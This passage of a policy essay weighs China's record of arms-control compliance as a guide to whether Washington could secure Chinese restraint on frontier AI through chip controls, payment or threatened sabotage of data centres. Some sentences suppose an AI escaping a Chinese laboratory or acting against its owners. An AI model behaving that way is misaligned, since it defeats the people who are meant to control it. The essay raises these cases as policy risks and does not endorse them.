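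Chinese negotiators also wanted the treaty to allow "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals. The other nuclear powers wanted exceptions for small explosions, according to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from a United Nations research institute. The United States wanted to allow up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, Russia 10 tonnes, and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China refused to name a figure, though the others thought it would want about 500 tonnes if there had to be one. The Independent reported in June 1996 that China had dropped its demand for peaceful explosions, and the final treaty allowed none of these exceptions.

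China conducted a nuclear test on 29 July 1996, its 45th by the Nuclear Weapon Archive's count, and announced a moratorium on testing from the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature. China's Foreign Ministry says only the United States, as host, signed earlier.

By then, China was the only country still testing. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992 and France in January 1996. The United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint* (1996) records complaints from New Zealand and Switzerland about a Chinese test in the final weeks of the talks.

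Japan went further and suspended its grants to China after a test in May 1995, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. China tested again that August, though some analysts believe it then cancelled an autumn test to avoid losing more aid. Most of Japan's aid came as cheap loans, which Tokyo never cut. After China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new $5.3 billion loan package, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants.

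China could also stop nuclear testing without giving up its deterrent. Its announcement of the moratorium, reproduced in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/522* (1996), said that it had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". Zou's report gives the same reason, and adds that China wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy.

China signed the test ban treaty even though it had military reasons to keep testing. Gill and Medeiros report that China's military scientists had deep misgivings, because the treaty would make it harder to modernise the arsenal. The treaty also made permanent a large gap in testing with the United States, which by then had carried out more than 1,000 tests, over 20 times as many as China.

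Protests and aid cuts didn't stop China from finishing the tests it thought it needed, so the needs of its weapons programme probably determined when it stopped testing. But without outside pressure, it would have had little reason to accept a permanent ban that its own scientists disliked. Gill and Medeiros think it accepted the ban largely for the sake of its image. Refusing would have meant opposing a treaty that nearly all developing countries and the other nuclear powers supported, after China had called for disarmament for decades.

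Washington may have offered something too, though the evidence for a deal is thin. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion piece in The Japan Times, cites a newspaper report that the US defence secretary offered China technology for simulating tests on computers in exchange for its signature.

China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). In October 1999, a Chinese official promised to try to speed up ratification, according to *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999). A week later the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. Neither country has ratified it since, so it is still not in force. China has had a moratorium on nuclear tests for 30 years, and no one has proved that China has broken it.

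In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 tremor near its test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, who thought the data fitted an explosion but could not rule out a natural event. The signal was weak, and he had data from only one station. The monitoring body for the nuclear test ban treaty, CTBTO (2026), detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller.

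China denies the charge, and its foreign ministry urged the United States to recommit to the moratorium, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. If the treaty were in force, Washington could request a site inspection, which would need 30 votes on a 51-member council. China had pressed for a high threshold during negotiations because it feared other countries would abuse inspections.

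### Missile exports

The United States pushed China much harder over missile exports, and China gave up less. The dispute was over sales, mainly to Pakistan and Iran, and China kept its own missiles and the factories that made them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among exporting countries to restrict sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and technology for them. China wasn't a member. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Kan, 1996) reports that the US government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had sent Pakistan components for the M-11, a short-range missile.

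Both times, Washington imposed sanctions and then lifted them, in 1992 and 1994, after Beijing promised to follow the regime's guidelines.

China's third promise earned it a larger reward. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that on 21 November 2000 China formally committed not to export the missile components and technology that the regime restricts. In exchange, the Clinton administration agreed not to punish China for its past sales to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing American companies' applications to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, a valuable business for China.

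Washington had made a similar trade over nuclear exports. In 1997, China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. The next year, President Clinton cleared the way for a nuclear cooperation agreement with China that had been on hold since 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* lists the episode.

The missile deal lasted less than a year. On 1 September 2001, the Bush administration blocked satellite exports again after China had apparently broken its promise, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), which does research for the US Congress. China had also said it would publish rules on missile exports, but it did not do so until August 2002. The head of US intelligence still regarded China as a "key supplier" of weapons technology after that (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

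American agencies made nearly all these judgments, and no one monitored the trade on behalf of both sides. The promises could also be read differently in good faith. For example, the two governments disputed whether the 2000 promise covered contracts that Chinese companies had already signed.

American sanctions seem to have affected Chinese policy, since Beijing made its promises while sanctions were in place or looming. But each promise also brought China sanctions relief or new business, so it was not simply giving in to pressure. Once China had received those benefits, Washington could punish a violation only by starting the sanctions process again.

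### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Other countries paid China to stop using CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet light.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out CFCs. China stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and that poor ones shouldn't have to pay to repair it. In June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. It would start at $160 million over three years and rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined a year later.

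China was also under some pressure to join the Montreal Protocol. The treaty restricts its members' trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and was due to extend this to products such as refrigerators, so China could have lost export markets by staying out. Joining was fairly easy, because chemical companies were developing substitutes, developing countries had an extra ten years to switch, and China could still make as many refrigerators as it liked.

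China closed its last authorised CFC factories in July 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline. But from about 2013, someone was again making CFC-11, one of these chemicals.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island recorded a jump in CFC-11 whenever the wind carried polluted air over them. The team used computer models of the weather to work out where that air had come from.

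Researchers found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Nature Asia reports that most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and was probably due to new, unreported production. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts eastern China's share of the estimated global increase at 40 to 60%. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese companies illegally using CFC-11 to make foam, as it recalls in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

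Nothing suggests that Beijing ordered this. According to The Conversation (2019), the authorities had found and closed some illegal factories over the previous few years. They stepped up inspections as the scandal grew, and the emissions soon fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), by some of the same scientists, estimates that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the increase began.

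So the national government broadly kept its promise while some Chinese companies broke it for years. American officials usually fear that Beijing itself would cheat, but a government can also sincerely agree to stop something and fail to notice that companies are still doing it. The data centres that train frontier AI are much harder to hide than small foam factories, though, and Beijing watches its AI companies more closely.

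### Commercial hacking

Of these cases, the agreement on commercial hacking best supports the view that American threats work. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. In the summer of 2015, with Xi due to visit Washington, American officials told reporters they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from such thefts.

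On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets that would help its companies compete, or knowingly support such theft. China avoided sanctions and Xi had a successful state visit, but Washington gave China no money or technology in return.

China also gave up very little in the agreement, which left both countries free to hack each other's governments and armed forces. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement would not have forbidden that.

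Known attacks did fall steeply. The security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were Chinese and found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

But most of that fall came too early for the agreement to have caused it. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates the decline from mid-2014, over a year before Obama and Xi met. It also reports that 13 groups were still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016. And FireEye could count only the attacks it detected, so some of the drop may have come from hackers getting better at hiding.

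American pressure may still have contributed to the earlier decline, which began just after prosecutors charged the five officers. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* says some in the Obama administration took the figures as proof that their approach had worked. SC Magazine's *China cyber incursions drop but more focused* reports that FireEye attributed the decline partly to the charges and the threat of sanctions, and partly to public exposure and changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time and bringing their hackers under tighter control, which he had reasons to do regardless of American pressure.

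In December 2018, American and British officials accused China of breaking the deal, and US prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets in a hacking campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. By then the United States had started a trade war, so China had less to gain from pleasing Washington. If the accusation is right, the threat of sanctions produced at most about three years of partial restraint.

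### Limits on nuclear forces

China has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it may own. Gill and Medeiros note that in the early 1980s China offered to consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988, it asked for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts first.

The United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them in the mid-1980s. By January 2026, the United States and Russia had about 10,500, a cut of more than 80%, and China had about 620, according to estimates in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. China still says the other two must reduce their arsenals before it joins in.

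For decades, China kept its nuclear arsenal small though no treaty required it to. In the 1990s, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston judged that China had the technical capacity to double or triple its nuclear forces. He thought American decisions would help determine whether it did.

China is now expanding its nuclear arsenal. NDTV's *US Accuses China Of Conducting 'Secret Nuclear Tests'* cites an estimate that China had added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, although the latest annual estimate shows a rise of only about 20. American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A common explanation is that China fears American missile defences and precision weapons could leave it unable to strike back after an attack. Its earlier restraint was real, but it depended on Chinese leaders feeling safe with a small force.

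Washington has tried to bring China into talks for years without success. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the talks had made little progress, so China may not have minded losing them.

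In August 2025, Trump suggested that China join him and Russia in nuclear disarmament talks. Beijing called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had let each side inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Such inspections would be especially unwelcome to a country with a smaller arsenal, which relies more on keeping its missiles hidden.

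Xi, Trump and Russia's President Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and didn't mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals.

China does accept smaller measures. It has agreed with Russia to give advance warning of missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States before long-range tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks China might accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to have that many and would still have room to grow.

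### Pressure, payment, status or self-interest?

| Case | What China gave up | What it had or kept | Who pressed or paid | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Test explosions | A working arsenal and a last series of tests | Most governments; Japan withheld grants | Apparently, though Washington alleges a secret test |
| Missile exports, 1991–2000 | Some foreign sales | Its own missiles | American sanctions, then satellite business | In part |
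| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1991 | A cheap industrial ingredient | Substitutes and extra time | An international fund; trade restrictions | Mostly, but companies made CFC-11 illegally for years |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | One kind of theft | All other espionage | American charges and threatened sanctions | Perhaps for a while |
| Nuclear force limits | Nothing | A growing arsenal | American requests | It made no promise |

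Self-interest fits all five cases best, in that China never gave up anything its leaders thought essential to their security. But it doesn't explain why China agreed to anything. China could have gone on selling missile parts or using CFCs, and its weapons scientists would have liked more tests. Whenever it did agree, other countries had made continuing less attractive.

American pressure worked best when the United States asked for little. The hacking agreement is the only one of the five that China accepted under threat without a clear reward, and it covered a single kind of spying. The sanctions over missile exports seem to have worked because Washington was willing to lift them and add a reward. American pressure has not produced any limit on China's nuclear forces.

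Payment explains the ozone case well. The scientific evidence that CFCs harmed everyone was already strong in 1987, but China waited for the money. This suggests that evidence of danger alone might not persuade the Party to stop an AI project. The comparison isn't exact, because ozone damage was slow and spread across the world, while an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could threaten the Party directly.

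Concern for its status was the biggest reason China stopped testing nuclear weapons, and the United States wasn't the main source of that concern. China cared about how it looked to developing countries, and being the only government still testing was embarrassing. The same concern puts much less pressure on China to limit its number of warheads, because it can present its refusal as fair by pointing out that the United States and Russia each have more than eight times as many.

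The two promises China kept best, on nuclear tests and ozone, were part of treaties with many members and independent monitoring. The two it seems to have broken, on missiles and hacking, were made to Washington alone, with no agreed way to check them. Four promises are too few to show whether the number of countries or the monitoring made the difference. It may have been neither, since nuclear tests and CFCs were also easier to detect than missile contracts or hacking.

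### How much is this like stopping AI?

In most of these cases, China gave up something that was not central to its goals. It could make refrigerators without CFCs, but it has no substitute for a more capable AI model. Its missile promises restricted only what it sold, as its draft export controls on AI would. The hacking agreement ruled out only one use of a technology, as does the 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Even when China banned gene-edited babies with little outside help, it gave up nothing of military value.

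The nuclear test ban is a much closer parallel to an AI pause. In 1996, China accepted an agreement that stopped it from improving a technology central to its security and froze its position far behind the United States. This is evidence against Goldstein and Salib's expectation that China would refuse any AI deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

China could do so because a country that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities after being attacked is fairly safe, even if the enemy has ten times as many nuclear warheads. It isn't clear that AI works this way. Leaders who believed that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else would not feel safe coming second.

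China also waited until it had finished its nuclear tests before it signed the test ban treaty. In AI, it is still short of chips and about half a year behind the United States, and its companies see a great deal left to build. Its position in AI looks more like its position on nuclear forces, where it is growing fast and won't discuss limits until the United States and Russia reduce their arsenals. If Beijing treats AI the same way, it will talk about risk, exchange warnings, and put off any limits until it has caught up.

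An American negotiator could respond by proposing a common ceiling a little above the best Chinese models, so that China could reach the ceiling before having to stop. The 700-launcher limit might appeal to Beijing for the same reason. But American companies would have to stop first, and perhaps stop using models they had already built.

None of the five cases involved a technology that might act against its owner. China's leaders worried instead about foreign attack, lost trade and their country's reputation. If they come to fear that AI could act against them, they might stop sooner than they have before, and with less inducement.

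## Have American chip controls and threats produced restraint?

When American sanctions led China to change its missile export policy, Washington had made a specific request and was willing to lift the sanctions once China met it. Washington has never attached a request like that to its controls on AI chips.

The controls limit how much computing a Chinese company can do. To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The computing required grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. A company with half the chips must train for twice as long, or settle for a smaller model or less text. It also has fewer chips for the experiments its engineers use to decide what to try next.

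According to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for nearly 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. It is now training a model with two trillion parameters. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) cites a Chinese media estimate that a model of that size needs the computing power of 30,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation.

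Withholding chips is denial. To turn it into compellence, Washington would have to add a demand and a believable promise to resume chip sales once China complied.

The chip controls were not designed to win Chinese restraint on AI. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Washington has eased the controls in return for other things, but there is no public record of it offering to do so in return for a pause, a slower pace or any other limit on Chinese AI.

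### What Washington got for easing the controls

The rules of 7 October 2022 restricted chips that had both high computing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that models could still be trained despite the slower connections. On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department replaced the connection-speed test with one for "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power relative to its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the new rules extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, to stop companies from passing chips on to China.

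Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is good at running models but poor at training them. The Trump administration banned those sales in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December, Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

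| Date | American step | What Washington sought in return |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Nothing |
| October 2023 | Bans the H800 and covers more countries | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Bans the H20 | Nothing |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Rare-earth magnets |
| September 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule | Suspension of China's new rare-earth controls |
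| December 2025 | Allows the H200 | A quarter of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Nothing |

So Washington does trade chips, but for minerals and money.

This history would also make an offer of relief hard to believe. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for about a year, and the H20 went from legal to banned and back within a few months. Congress may soon make relief harder to promise by writing controls into law, which a president can't easily bargain away. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that on 12 November 2026 three House committee chairmen asked for four chip-control measures in the annual defence bill.

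### Chips for rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The Commerce Department moved to stop this on 16 November. Under the new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the centre will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*). DeepSeek's two-trillion-parameter model would need around 40 times the threshold.

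The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington suspects smugglers divert them to China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

The rule seems to have come more from a scandal than from a strategy for dealing with China. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal drove it.

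Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States. In 2025, Amodei was less worried about rented chips than sold ones, because America can cut off a renter at once, while a company that owns its chips can go on making "model after model". Rented computing would also suit a bargain better than chip sales, because Washington could supply it for as long as China kept an agreement and stop if China broke it. But Beijing might not want its AI industry to depend on computing that Washington could cut off.

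### How short of chips is China?

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which would be about 94% of the two countries' total. Much of China's computing power comes from abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented overseas computing to provide a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that, before the new rule, the institute had forecast that nearly a third would come from renting and another 7% from smuggling by the end of 2027.

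Even losing all its rented computing, about a third of its total, would set China back by only a little under two months. This rough estimate assumes that each doubling of computing power is equivalent to a little over three months of progress, so losing a third would undo a bit more than half a doubling. A company that rents most of its chips would be set back far more than the average.

Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies probably made around 100 times as many of the American-designed chips. He blamed China's lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

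Chinese developers themselves complain about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that computing power was the company's biggest constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, he says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips and buys any it can find at a reasonable price. He also says it takes four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to match one from Nvidia. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. The Chinese media estimate of what DeepSeek's new model needs implies a ratio of only two to one.

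Liang could use these complaints to raise money, so they aren't neutral evidence, but they fit what the company is doing. DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei chips, which Liang called one of its biggest strategic bets, and to follow its two-trillion-parameter model with one four times as large. The shortage has led the company to economize and look for other suppliers, but not to lower its ambitions.

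Some companies may be getting round the controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. But he didn't show that the chips were in China, and the companies could have rented them in other countries.

### Why China bought so few H200s

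Chinese companies wanted H200 chips, but their own government held them back. It was therefore misleading for Bessent to say in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200 as they tried to build their own chips (reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

In January, Alibaba and ByteDance were ready to order more than 200,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Beijing told companies to stop buying them, then said it would approve purchases only in special cases such as university laboratories, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips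 each, but the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that very few of the chips had shipped (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China.

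In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* adds that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

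Beijing wants to protect Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on American ones. It also reportedly worries that the American chips contain hidden weaknesses, because they must pass through US territory for Washington to collect its 25% cut.

This weakens the case for using chips as leverage. The Chinese government is leaving 600,000 of them in Hong Kong while its companies pay triple the old price, so it is unlikely to halt its AI industry to get more. It might value Blackwell chips or a long-term guarantee of supply more highly, but Washington has offered neither.

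### Distillation

Distillation saves a company short of chips some of the work. Its engineers send a stronger model a huge number of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. The answers are especially useful if they include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which is one reason some American companies hide it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a distilled model tends to pick up the original's mannerisms, and he hoped researchers could turn this into a statistical test for distillation.

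In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious" distillation efforts. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, since developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the charge is that Chinese companies distilled other developers' models without permission.

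Cracking down on distillation is also a form of denial. ChinaTalk reckons that distillation closes about half of the lead that America's computing power would otherwise give. If that is right, stopping distillation could slow China more than the new rule on rented chips, but it would give Beijing no more reason to pause a dangerous project.

### China pushes back with rare earths

On 29 September 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by one on its trade blacklist. *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reports that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. China promised "necessary measures" in response.

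Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and other products. The controls even covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, much as American chip rules cover foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software, and talked of cancelling a meeting with Xi. China's commerce ministry replied that its controls were defensive and were not a ban, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

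The two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule.

This is closer to compellence than anything Washington has done with chips. China wanted a particular rule removed, withheld something that American factories needed, and relented when Washington did. The pressure kept working for a while afterward. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. According to Reuters, the United States also avoided blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for fear of escalation.

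The November 2026 rule put that understanding at risk. The next day, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. An easy one would be to let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States lapse as scheduled on 27 November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

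Washington gave up a fairly technical rule about subsidiaries when China threatened America's supply of magnets. Forcing China to halt frontier AI is a far bigger demand, and Beijing would presumably resist it harder.

### Could the threat of sabotage stop a project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, which wouldn't require controlling a rival's supplies. Its authors are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google, and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

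The argument starts from each country's fear of being dominated by the other. If China were close to building a superintelligence that could disarm America, Washington would act before China could use it. It could have spies or hackers quietly spoil the training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. China could do the same to an American project. On this view, attacking data centres is much easier than protecting them, because they are large, fragile and hard to hide. Each government should therefore expect any bid for dominance to fail, and so have little reason to make one.

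The paper describes this as roughly the current situation and proposes ways to make it more stable. It suggests that governments make clear which projects would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

If the threat worked, China might hold back without being persuaded or signing a treaty. But an American project that aimed at dominance would be just as exposed to it, so this approach poorly suits people who want America to win the race.

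The biggest difficulty is detecting the project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and the decisive advance might be a better algorithm. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of noticing a bid for dominance in time and an 80% chance of stopping it once noticed. The rival would then stop the project only 40% of the time. A government that expected success to bring world dominance might well accept that risk.

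It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI models improve gradually, without an event as obvious as an army crossing a border, and the same training run could lead to a better chatbot or to something much more dangerous. A government might attack too early out of nervousness or wait too long out of caution.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer could likewise keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume training in another data centre.

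Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. A government retaliating against a nuclear attack has little left to lose, but here it would be striking first. If its rival doubts that it would dare, the threat won't deter.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that neither country would let the other reach AGI first without responding. They see this as useful, but the essay presents it as alarming because neither government could be sure how close the other was, and that uncertainty might push either into attacking data centres. Like FP Analytics, the essay also raises concerns about Taiwan, which makes the chips that American companies rely on.

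No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, or to have stopped its own for fear of sabotage. The theory that the threat of sabotage produces restraint is therefore untested, and the first test might lead to war.

### Do the controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters say chip controls create the conditions for a deal. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that democracies with a large enough lead could leave their adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Under that bargain, the adversaries would stop competing with the democracies and share in the benefits of AI.

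China's anger over the controls is some evidence that they give Washington leverage. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Xi admitted in April 2025 that China lacked key technologies, and urged the Party to "face up to the gap". But after four years of controls, Washington has yet to name a limit on AI that China could accept in return for relief from them.

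Even Amodei, the best-known supporter of chip controls, thought a joint pause would depend on persuasion rather than on the controls. He told ChinaTalk that two competing superpowers would give up or pause the technology only if they had truly compelling evidence that it endangered them both. He didn't think anyone had such evidence yet, and said that finding it should be the "number one task" of people who want a pause.

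Critics think the controls make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review argues that the controls block any international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China. Officials in Beijing describe them as containment. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes the foreign ministry calling the November rule "economic coercion". An official who believes that will probably be suspicious when Americans ask China to slow down for everyone's safety.

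But the Cairo Review overstates its case. Since it appeared, China has agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States, and Xi has begun to talk about the risk of losing control of AI. The Chinese account of his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, three days after the November rule, called for more coordination on AI safety and didn't mention the chip restrictions. The controls may have made Beijing more suspicious, but they haven't stopped it from discussing AI safety with Washington.

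American chip controls have probably sped up China's efforts to make its own chips. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9% the day after the rule came out, while shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6%. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China's priority was to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years, and that the timeline had "accelerated". But China had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022, so it would surely have tried to catch up anyway.

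How soon China can match American chips matters to both sides of the argument. Amodei thought in 2025 that it might take 10 to 15 years, long after the period he considers critical. If he is right, the controls will still constrain China when they are most needed. If Wong's shorter timetable is more accurate, American leverage is already shrinking, and Washington would do better to trade it for concessions soon.

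### What is left to cooperate on?

Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation could look like while Washington keeps the best chips from China. The two governments can still make small agreements, such as to warn each other about accidents or compare safety tests, without trading any chips. Lee thinks each country mainly wants to keep the other from establishing a "chokepoint" over its technology, and these agreements don't create one.

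A joint pause is much harder to combine with the controls. If both countries stopped training stronger models, China would have less use for extra training chips, and America would have less reason to withhold them. But if the controls stayed, China would be accepting a limit on its models while America continued to restrict its supply of chips. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington meant to resume first, with a bigger lead.

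Washington might offer chips that are good for running existing models but poor for training new ones, as the H20 was. Chinese companies would probably buy them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. Beijing may be less keen, because it wants companies to run their models on Chinese chips, and this is the kind of chip it most wants to make at home. It still needs foreign chips for training and is letting in limited numbers of H200s for that purpose, but the American offer would exclude such chips.

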